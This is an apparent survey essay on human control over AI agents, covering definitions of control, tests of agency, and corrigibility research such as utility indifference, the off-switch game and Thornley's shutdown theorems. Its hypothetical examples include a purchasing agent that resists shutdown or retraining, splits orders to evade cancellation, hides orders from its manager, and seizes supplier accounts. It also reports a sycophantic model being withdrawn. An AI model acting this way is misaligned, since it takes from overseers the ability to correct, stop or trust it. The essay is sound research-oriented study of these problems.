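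| One understands it | She can't tell why it chose a supplier | It knows how it trained the model, but not the firm's business |
| One can monitor it | She reads the orders on Fridays | It never sees them |
| One can intervene | She can cancel orders until they ship and change the limits | It can retrain the model |
| One can change or stop it | She can revoke the login | It can replace the model |

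The aspects aren't equally important under Dennett's definition. Intervening and stopping are ways of driving the agent into another state. Understanding and monitoring help the manager do this well, but someone who only understands and monitors the agent doesn't control it. A thing can also follow a person's wishes without her having any control over it, as a neighbour's dog might by being quiet at night. Adding up the five aspects is therefore a poor way to compare two controllers, but the list is a good way to find out what is missing, which here is someone who both understands the model and sees what it buys.

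Nyholm's distinction between direct and indirect control matters less than it might seem. People can't will themselves into a good mood, but someone who knows that a run in the forest cheers her up can control her mood fairly well by going for one. In an Alignment Forum post, tsvibt (2022) uses "transmission" for cases where X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z, which is how the manager controls the firm's orders. Each link can fail. If the agent interpreting the manager's instruction, the agent choosing a suitable order and the supplier delivering it each succeed 95 percent of the time, the manager gets what she wanted in about 86 percent of cases. Still, a passenger who can't drive has more control over where she ends up if a good chauffeur drives than if she drives herself.

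Nyholm also distinguishes between more and less robust control. He warns that people may control an AI system along all five dimensions in a laboratory but find it much harder to control once it is in use elsewhere. In Shepherd's terms, a laboratory test measures control across a narrow set of circumstances.

### Meaningful human control

If several people share control, it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Diplomats and campaigners worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, responded by demanding "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

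Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough. A soldier whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, and the weapon won't fire without him, but he has no information on which to base a decision. They borrow from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who ask whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs help, agree that he ought to go out, and be unable to. His own mind keeps him indoors, but through a process that doesn't respond to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say his behaviour is under causal control but not rational control, and they apply the same distinction to a weapon and its crew.

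They arrive at two necessary conditions, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires the system to respond both to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. They adapt the test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that passes would register children at the target if there were any, and wouldn't if there were none. It would also change its behaviour if the facts changed what the people in charge had reason to do. Getting the right answer isn't sufficient. In one of their examples, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies labels new pictures correctly, but it does so by looking for snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

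A purchasing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the manager tells it to avoid a supplier because that supplier doesn't pay its drivers. The agent obeys for a year, but when the supplier changes its name, the agent starts buying from it again because it was tracking the name and not the manager's reason for avoiding the supplier.

The tracing condition requires that people be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person who designed or operated it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the analogy of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Aircraft have systems that steer them away from collisions, and a pilot should check before takeoff that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he checked but an engineer had designed the system badly, responsibility may trace back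 to the engineer.

Neither meaningful human control nor control in Dennett's sense guarantees the other. The tracking condition doesn't say whose reasons count, so the relevant ones may belong to a designer or a legislator. A weapon that won't fire at a hospital may therefore be under meaningful human control even though its operator can't make it fire, and he has less control over it in Dennett's sense than he would over a rifle. If someone could steer a weapon wherever she liked but nobody could find out afterwards who she was, she would control it in Dennett's sense, but it might not be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful human control isn't always good, because a system can faithfully track bad reasons.

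Tracing also assigns responsibility only after the fact. Knowing that the engineer is to blame for a collision doesn't give the pilot any way to avoid it. Courts have good reason to want traceability, and it gives designers a reason to be careful, but a system could satisfy the tracing condition even after everybody had lost the ability to stop it.

### Control with no controlled side

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes the idea of getting a chosen result further than Dennett does, because the definition doesn't mention B. They call whoever sets the goals an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a "system". The two can overlap, as when a teacher is part of the system she uses to get her class through the curriculum. For the wholesaler, the firm is the entity, and the system includes the manager, the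 agent, the ordering software and the delivery vans.

Chin and colleagues think an entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and to reset them, as a jobseeker does when they give up on one kind of work and apply for another. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough variety, in Ashby's sense, to deal with whatever disturbs it. They include timing in variety, because a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the heater. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, since a heater whose owner never lets it run at full power may not give enough heat in a blizzard.

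The last requirement is that the goals of the system's parts be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but they can have other goals that don't interfere with deliveries. Alignment can conflict with variety. Rules that keep drivers working towards the company's goals also stop them from finding a way round a closed road, so the company may have to give up some control over the driving to keep control of the deliveries.

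The delivery company example shows how people could control their affairs without controlling an AI system in detail. Chin and colleagues go further and say their framework doesn't require people to control AI at all. This is plausible when people can do without the AI. If the wholesaler's agent became impossible to direct, the manager could cut off its access to the firm's money and order by telephone, and the firm would still control its stock. The claim is also plausible when nobody controls an AI system outside the firm but the system doesn't interfere with the firm.

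Leaving the controlled system out of the definition of control, as Chin and colleagues do, is less plausible once people depend on that system. Suppose the agent that buys the firm's stock can't be replaced, takes no instructions, and happens to share the firm's aim of keeping the shelves full. The firm gets what it wants every day, so it seems to be in control. Then the owners decide to sell office furniture, and the agent goes on buying napkins. The firm now fails the requirement that an entity be able to reset its goals, because it can choose a new goal but has no means of pursuing it. To be in control in the full sense, the firm must be able to redirect the agent, replace it or manage without it. The definition therefore has to take account of the controlled system after all, at least when people can't do without that system.

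Chin and colleagues define control in terms of achieving goals, but they avoid the simplest way of confusing it with success. An entity can be in control of a goal and still miss it, as when a skilled surgeon loses a patient, provided the goal was plausible and the entity had a high chance of achieving it. Success by chance doesn't count as control.

A subtler version is harder to avoid. On this account, an entity is in control, without further qualification, if it sets only plausible goals and has systems that can reliably achieve them. A prisoner who gives up wanting to leave and aims only to do fifty press-ups a day meets this standard, because his goal is attainable and he reliably achieves it through effort. A free person with larger ambitions, some of them out of reach, doesn't meet it. If people gradually stopped wanting anything that AI systems prevented them from having, they would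 count as regaining control.

Chin and colleagues would probably reply that the prisoner's ability to set goals has shrunk, and they count a partial loss of that ability as a loss of control. But showing that it has shrunk requires a standard other than his present goals. Their narrower notion of being in control of a particular goal could supply one. One can take the same list of goals for the prisoner and the free person, including going for a walk and visiting a friend, and ask which of them each could reliably achieve if he chose to. The prisoner would do much worse. This comparison applies Dennett's "whichever" question about the radio to a person's whole life, and it also requires deciding which outcomes belong in the normal range.

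## Does the controlled side have to be an agent?

If a definition of control has to mention a controlled thing, it should also say what kinds of things can be controlled. One answer is that the thing must be an agent, because controlling something means getting it to act as one wishes when it might have acted otherwise. A carpenter uses her hammer, but it would be odd to say she controls it, because the hammer does nothing of its own that she could direct.

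In *The Subject and Power*, the philosopher Michel Foucault (1982) gave a strong version of this view, writing that power is "exercised only over free subjects". By "free" he meant able to choose among several ways of behaving. Power in his sense is action upon other people's actions. A government that taxes tobacco, for example, leaves smokers free to buy it but makes them less likely to. Foucault called this kind of action "government", in a broad sixteenth-century sense that covered governing children, families and the sick as well as states.

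Foucault distinguishes power from violence, which acts on a body or a thing. His example is a slave in chains. The master constrains the slave physically, but Foucault doesn't count this as a relationship of power, because the slave has no possible actions left for the master to influence. If people could never refuse, power would be no different from physical causation. Foucault uses a separate word, "capacity", for people's ability to modify, use, consume or destroy things.

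If control requires power in this sense, a purchasing manager controls her AI agent when it follows an instruction it could have ignored, but not when she revokes its login.

### Thermostats, rats and people held down

Ordinary speech supports this view less than the hammer example suggests. People say that a road worker controls a pneumatic drill, and that an apprentice who keeps hitting her thumb needs to control her hammer better. They also talk about controlling fires, skids, weeds and sneezes. They seem to reserve the word for things that are likely to go wrong if nobody handles them properly, whether or not those things are agents. Talk of controlling a hammer sounds odd because hammers seldom go wrong.

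A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and the room makes no choices. Pest controllers want fewer rats in a building, and a trap achieves this without the rats having to comply with anything, whether or not they could have decided to stay away.

Physical restraint is a harder case for Foucault's side, because the person under restraint is an agent. When two police officers pin down a man who has been fighting them, they say they have him under control, because they have made his refusal irrelevant. They wouldn't have said so a minute earlier, when they were shouting at him to stop and he could still refuse.

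Foucault could accept all this, because he was defining power and didn't claim that control is the same thing. Anyone who uses his argument to show that only agents can be controlled has to assume that control and power are the same, and these examples are evidence against that.

On Dennett's later view, control requires the controller to be an agent of sorts, but not the thing controlled. His 2019 lecture *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* distinguishes control from causation by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. An archer causes an arrow's flight but can't correct it after release, whereas a drone pilot can correct the drone's course throughout its flight.

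This leaves open whether the controlled side has to be an agent. The drone is no more an agent than the arrow, but its pilot can steer it in flight. Dennett also counts a thing's degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. A drone's remote control needs a knob, button or joystick for each degree of freedom, and the pilot cannot control any that lacks one. A purchasing agent has many, including the supplier, quantity and date of each order and the wording of every email. Being an agent gives the controller more to control, but a thing can have degrees of freedom without being an agent.

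### One relation or two

An appealing compromise is to say that "control" stands for two relations. The first, which would be Foucault's "capacity", can hold between a controller and anything at all. The second, which would be his "power", requires the controlled side to be an agent.

Some words do have two meanings in this way, and one way to check is to use the word once in both senses. "The bank lent him money and was covered in reeds" sounds like a joke because "bank" can't mean both things at once. "The guards controlled the gates and the prisoners" sounds normal, which suggests that "control" has one meaning that covers both gates and prisoners.

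The compromise also sorts cases by what is being controlled, but the method matters more. Rats learn to avoid food that has made them ill, so pest controllers use poisons that take days to work. Unlike a trap that shuts on the rats, this method depends on predicting what they will choose to eat. The police officers shouted at the man before pinning him, so they used both methods on him within a minute. Foucault himself says capacity and power always overlap in practice. In his example, a school combines the layout of its building with lessons, surveillance, rewards and punishments.

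Control is better described as one relation, which Dennett's earlier definition describes well enough, that can be brought about by several means. The controlled side has to be an agent only for the means that depend on what it decides, so control in general doesn't require one. Someone who wants to control an AI system therefore has to know whether it is enough of an agent for the means she plans to use.

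### Mueller's runaway train

In a 2023 post for the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller argued that AI systems aren't agents because machines have no purposes or values of their own. People set their objectives, and only living things can meaningfully have preferences. To act against its program, a machine would have to be alive, which would require physical independence, the ability to program itself, a survival instinct and the ability to reproduce. Mueller thinks greater intelligence doesn't bring machines any closer to this. Cockroaches survive and multiply without being very intelligent, while computers depend on people for energy and parts, and can be switched off. In his view, an autonomous weapon that kills people nobody meant it to kill is out of control in the same way as a runaway train, and the people who programmed and deployed it are responsible.

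Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, also think AI remains subject to control, but they don't regard it as value-free. They argue that it seems out of control because of how power works in society, and that the real worry is that those who control it may not serve the public interest.

Some of Mueller's factual premises still hold for later systems. AI still runs on hardware and electricity that people supply, and no machine can gather the materials to build another like itself, though software can spread without doing this, as computer worms do. According to *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), people also still set most of the final goals.

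Other premises look weaker. Mueller's description of software as the instructions that people give to machines fits language models poorly. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data with fairly general learning methods, and they don't write the rules it ends up following. They also don't always get the behaviour they want. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had to withdraw because it became sycophantic after a change apparently meant to make it more agreeable and supportive. They also describe agents that work out their own sub-goals. An agent asked for a cinema ticket, for example, might check schedules and reviews without being told to. Some systems adapt through further training while they carry out a task, which is a limited form of the self-programming that Mueller thought machines lacked.

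His claim that only living things have preferences is partly about what "preference" means, so no new system could refute it on its own. But the claim doesn't matter much for control. A fine can change what a company does, even though a company isn't a living organism, and it can't deter a virus, even though a virus multiplies as living things do.

The comparison with a train is reasonable as a point about blame, but it is misleading about how to regain control. A blocked track may be enough to stop a runaway train, because the train doesn't look for another line. Blocking one route may not stop the purchasing agent. If a supplier rejects its order, the agent may well try another supplier, even when the order was a mistake. One of Mueller's own examples, a guided missile, also adjusts its course to serve a purpose that came from someone else. It homes in on a target its user has chosen and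 turns if the target turns.

### A test that ignores where purposes come from

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This test doesn't depend on who supplied the system's purpose. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

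Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese chooses right.

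Suppose an experimenter now changes the ice so that the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.25. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 chance of cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.7 chance. After enough trials to learn this, the mouse should choose left, because it still wants cheese but its actions have different effects.

Further changes can show what the mouse wants. If its chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse has no reason to respond even to changes in where the cheese is. If it kept responding, something other than the effects of its choice would have to explain its behaviour.

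The mouse also needs a chance to find out what has changed. If the experimenter alters the ice for just one trial without warning, the mouse will still choose to go right, even if it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues note that with people, it's usually enough to tell them about the change.

### Applying the test

Take the earlier room, whose heater supplied −0.4x degrees of warmth, and suppose someone rewires the heater so that it removes that much warmth instead. The room now follows

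x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.4x(t) − 1 = 1.3x(t) − 1,

and if it starts at the target, it goes to −1, −2.3 and about −4. The colder the room gets, the more the thermostat cools it. The thermostat responds to the temperature but not to a change in how its own signals affect the temperature, so it fails the test. However, designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, even though the thermostat alone isn't.

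Kenton and colleagues reach similar verdicts about reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer is training a program to play a game and swaps the left and right buttons. If training continues, the program will learn the new layout. If training is over and the numbers inside the program no longer change, it will generally keep pressing the old buttons. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

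A deployed language-model agent is harder to classify. Its model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but it keeps receiving new text. Suppose a supplier starts packing twice as many napkins into each case. The purchasing agent might notice from the stock records that the shelves are too full, or the manager might tell it about the change, and it could then order half as many cases. By this reasoning, the agent passes the test that the game-playing program failed, because it has adapted to a change in the effects of its orders without being retrained.

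A tester could check whether the agent adjusts its figure because of what its orders would achieve. In some runs, she could tell the agent about the larger cases but add that the manager now sets every quantity herself and ignores the agent's figure. If the agent halved its figure just as often in those runs, it might be reacting to the mention of larger cases instead.

### Why the answers differ

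The purchasing agent changed how it orders napkins, though someone could object that it hasn't adapted because its model is a fixed function. The model takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next, and the agent orders fewer cases because the model received different text.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) explain how both can be true in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a chosen frame of reference, which sets where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Kenton and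 colleagues also accept that their test's results depend on the choice of variables.

| What counts as the system | What changes | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat | The heater starts to cool the room | No |
| The thermostat and its designers | The same, and the designers know | Yes |
| The game-playing program after training | The buttons swap places | Generally no |
| The program and its training process | The same | Yes |
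| The purchasing agent's model, as a fixed function | Each case holds twice as many napkins | No |
| The purchasing agent with its records and instructions | The same | Probably, once it has information about the change |

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that seems too strong when someone has a practical reason for asking. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but the police measure a car's speed relative to the road because that is what matters for safety. The purchasing manager influences her agent mainly through what it reads, so she should count its instructions and records as part of the system and ask whether its orders change. The company that built the agent can retrain the model, so it also has reason to look at the training process.

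### Recent arguments about language-model agents

The word "agent" in a product's description is little help in working out what kind of system it is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) gives examples of what people now call agents, including a system that searches the web, runs code and automates scientific experiments, and language models prompted to play roles in a conversation.

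*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues for treating some systems as agents in a fuller sense. Its main examples are characters that observe, reflect and plan in a simulated town called Smallville. The software around each character calls on a language model to form a plan based on the character's beliefs and desires, which are also what people use to explain each other's actions. This design supports the case for agency if changing the beliefs or desires changes the plan as one would expect.

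*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that attributing agency to language models is a mistake. Their outputs come from a probabilistic mapping learned from data, and any meaning they have is derived rather than the model's own. Models usually pick each word partly at random, but Keshet argues that this doesn't amount to choosing, and that a model isn't committed to what it writes.

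Keshet is right about randomness. A die can land on different numbers, but it can't refuse to land on any of them. Foucault's condition must therefore require more than varied output if it is to mean anything for language models. However, Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which demands more than control by instruction does. If the purchasing agent reliably orders fewer cases when the manager tells it that the cases have become larger, she can control it by instruction, even if it would make no sense to blame it for a bad order.

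### If agency comes in degrees

Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than drawing a single line between agents and everything else. The capacities are representing its surroundings and options, pursuing goals, working out the expected value of its options, choosing between them, planning, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this more or less independently. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little of any of these, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts work when the floor gets dusty has more. Chai and Railton compare systems by their profiles across all seven because a system might, for example, plan well but learn slowly.

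A definition can treat agency as a matter of degree and still set a minimum. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires at least partial versions of five elements: a standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal of what is significant, selection within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. The purchasing agent plausibly has them all, including revision, since it orders earlier when deliveries are late. But meeting the minimum doesn't show how strongly it has any of them.

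*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition but treats agency as a matter of degree. One of its scales runs from contextual to parametric to reflective adaptation. If "contextual" means responding to new input and "parametric" means changing the numbers inside the model, the purchasing agent adapts contextually and a model in training adapts parametrically. We can then describe how the two differ without calling only one of them an agent.

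Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means the model does no better than choosing at random, and 1 means it uses its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build as tall a tower as it can out of blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 10 centimetres, and full use of its abilities would give 30. If it builds a tower of 25 centimetres, its score is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.75. The score distinguishes a model that lacks the abilities a task requires from one that has them but doesn't fully use them.

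*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the layout of a grid without making the task harder, to check whether the agent pursues its goal equally well. It also tests whether the model's internal activations contain information about the goal. Changing the layout isn't quite the same as Kenton and colleagues' test, which would change what the agent's moves do, such as making "left" move it right.

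If agency comes in degrees, different means of control require different amounts of it. To follow an instruction, a system has to represent what it has been told to do and then do it. To respond to a threat, it also has to weigh the penalty against what it would gain by disobeying. If the penalty is a suspension next month, the system has to consider next month when it places an order today. A system might therefore follow instructions well but ignore threats, and its manager would be wrong to conclude from the failed threats that it has no agency.

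More agency can make control easier in some ways and harder in others. A simple robot vacuum cleaner may need a barrier across every doorway, whereas the manager can stop her agent from using a supplier by writing one sentence. But the flexibility that lets the agent find another supplier when one is out of stock could also help it get around a restriction.

Underestimating a system's agency is usually worse than overestimating it. Someone who threatens a system that can't respond to threats may soon notice that nothing has changed, as long as she checks. But if she relies on a barrier because she thinks the system can't work around it, she may have no reason to check. If the purchasing agent started splitting large orders to avoid cancellation, the manager would see only orders below €1,500 on her Friday list.

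## Corrigibility: systems that accept correction and shutdown

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. An AI purchasing agent that splits its orders so that the manager won't cancel them is working against her corrections, even if it means no harm. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions. The system must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it changes itself, and any system it builds must be corrigible too.

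A chess program accepts shutdown because it doesn't represent the possibility of being stopped. Shutdown becomes a problem when an agent has a goal and its model of the world includes its off switch. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". The purchasing agent has a reason to stay on, even without fear, because it can't fill shelves while it is off. It has a similar reason to avoid retraining, since a version of it with a different goal might let the shelves go empty.

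One remedy would be to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues expect a capable agent to look for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They think a system that searches for ways to harm its makers is a failure even if the search finds nothing. They want the system to have no incentive to resist, rather than an incentive it can't act on.

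### Making a system indifferent to its off switch

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's alternative was to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

Soares and colleagues studied this idea in a small model where an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to have no reason to prevent or cause a button press, to build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

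Suppose the purchasing agent values a normal month's work at 10, and the chance that the manager will tell it to shut down is 0.5. It could hide its worst orders from her, which would cut that chance to 0.1, or place absurd orders, which would raise it to 0.9. Either trick takes effort and reduces the value of a month's work to 9. The agent's choice depends on how much it scores for shutting down when told.

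| Score for shutting down | Leave the manager alone | Hide orders | Place absurd orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the score is too low, the agent deceives the manager to stay on, and if it is too high, the agent misbehaves so that she will turn it off. A score of 10 works here, but only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent has a new reason to stay on if it then wins the lottery.

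Utility indifference keeps adjusting the score. If U_N is the agent's normal goal and U_S is a goal that rewards shutting down, an agent that takes action a and then sees someone press the button gets U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a].

For any action the agent takes, the correction makes its expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button. The agent therefore won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then the correction is fixed and only U_S depends on what the agent does next.

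However, an agent built this way chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it writes another program to chase late deliveries, and making that program obey the button would take an extra second of computing. The agent will skip that step, however much damage the program could do after a shutdown. Soares and colleagues think this failure will be hard to fix, because it follows from the same balancing that makes the agent indifferent.

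They also found that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, and since the agent counts only those cases, it values the arm at 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead plan to do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

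Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later version called causal indifference. The agent prepares both for the button being pressed and for it being left alone, but ignores any effect its actions have on which happens. It therefore has a reason to build programs that stop when told. It would also have no use for the arm, since half of all tosses would still land tails. But it has no reason to make sure the manager knows enough to press the button when she should.

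### The off-switch game

Indifference removes the reason to resist shutdown without giving the agent a reason to allow it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for such a reason by modeling a robot that aims to satisfy its user's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

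Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large order that would be worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Placing the order is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the agent asks and the manager never makes mistakes, she approves the order only if it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent does best by leaving the decision to her because it learns from her answer whether the order is good.

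If the manager chooses wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the agent would be wrong to place the order. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an agent that leans towards acting should defer only if the human makes mistakes less often than it would. If the agent were 95 percent sure that the order was good, it should defer only to a manager who was wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

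Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. They also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She lets an action worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means worse judgement. For stakes of 10, she errs about 12 percent of the time if β is 5 and 42 percent of the time if β is 30. In the example, the agent would therefore ask the first manager and overrule the second.

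Overruling people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the same calculation could lead a system to overrule adults if it became confident enough in itself or thought little enough of their judgement.

A rational human can also lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the human and the agent each know things the other doesn't. Suppose the agent has learned that a supplier will close tomorrow, which makes a large order today worth 10 for certain, but it can't tell the manager in time. Given what she knows, she would sensibly cancel the order, so the agent gets a higher payoff by not asking her. This would be fine if the agent's payoffs captured everything she cared about, but they may leave out the value she places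 on being asked.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

In the off-switch game, the agent's uncertainty is accurate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programming error makes it inaccurate. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the game, in which a system learns what a person wants from what she does.)

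In Carey's example, shutting down is worth 0 and going ahead is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. Going ahead is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But one system in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. Both values are above 0, so the faulty system treats an order to stop as a human mistake and goes ahead anyway. In 5 percent of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the human could gain at best.

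Carey also considers a system with a built-in override that stops it whatever it calculates. The human then gains 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the override applies if it can. Rewarding the system heavily for shutting down doesn't help either, since a system without the error would then shut down too and do no work.

Soares and colleagues describe a system that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would watch people closely to find out. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should drug them.

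Carey argues that people need a shutdown button mainly when everything else has gone wrong, including the system's beliefs. To be corrigible through uncertainty alone, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and Carey thinks reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. The off-switch game still has some use, since a system that is unsure about the right things has one less reason to resist shutdown, but this uncertainty is a poor substitute for a button that works even when the system has a bug.

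### Defining control over shutdown

The four conditions for corrigibility are informal, and Carey and Everitt wanted a definition they could prove theorems about. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements, each of which closes a loophole left by the other two.

The system must be obedient, meaning that it and anything it has built will certainly shut down if the human asks. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" means that we suppose the request is made, even if the human would never have made it, so a system can't qualify just by keeping her from asking.

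It must also ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever she would expect to be better off with it, given what she knows. An obedient chatbot that flattered its user into never leaving would fail this requirement.

Finally, the system must be cautious enough that shutting it down would not leave the manager below some acceptable level. Suppose the purchasing agent moved all the firm's supplier accounts into its own name. Even if it shut down whenever asked and the manager judged perfectly when to ask, she would never ask, because the firm would run out of stock within a week.

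Carey and Everitt prove that a system which meets all three requirements leaves the human at or above that acceptable level on average. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to "non-obstruction". Non-obstruction means that the human would do at least as well with the system running as with it shut down, even if her goals changed, as long as the change didn't make her less vigilant.

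A system can also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what he wants, and then does the opposite of what he asks. It shuts down exactly when he would want it to, but if he came to care about having his instructions followed, it would fail to do what he wanted every time. He has no more control over it than the owner of the stuck radio has over which station it plays. Non-obstruction and Dennett's 1984 definition of control both depend on what would happen if the person wanted something else, but non-obstruction applies this test to shutdown and Dennett's definition applies it to a thing's states in general.

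The definition still permits some manipulation. A system that cured cancer could also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, if on balance they were better off with it running. Carey and Everitt raise the more basic problem that vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human. If a developer could write that down, she could build a system to pursue it directly and would have much less need for an off switch. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions that people can reverse. These might work well in practice, but the proofs require vigilance with certainty, and nobody knows how much of the guarantee holds under an approximation.

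Even if a system obeys shutdown commands, someone must define what shutdown involves. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and if a system has handed its work over to other systems, cutting its power does little to stop that work.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) examines why it is hard to build an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone, rather than trying to prevent or cause its pressing. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will try to prevent someone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause someone to press it. He also proves that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. His last theorem is that the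 more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about the future, the more it will give up now to influence the button later, and most useful work requires some patience.

Any agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of these conditions, though they look harmless. One, for example, is that an agent's preference between two options must not depend on what other options it has. Thornley therefore treats the list as a guide to where a solution might be.

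Thornley's own proposal is to build agents that can't rank some outcomes. Someone torn between a job in Lisbon and one in Oslo may stay torn if the Lisbon job offers another €100 a year. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra €100 would make her prefer Lisbon. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown will prefer to stay on if doing so has any small advantage, but an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference.

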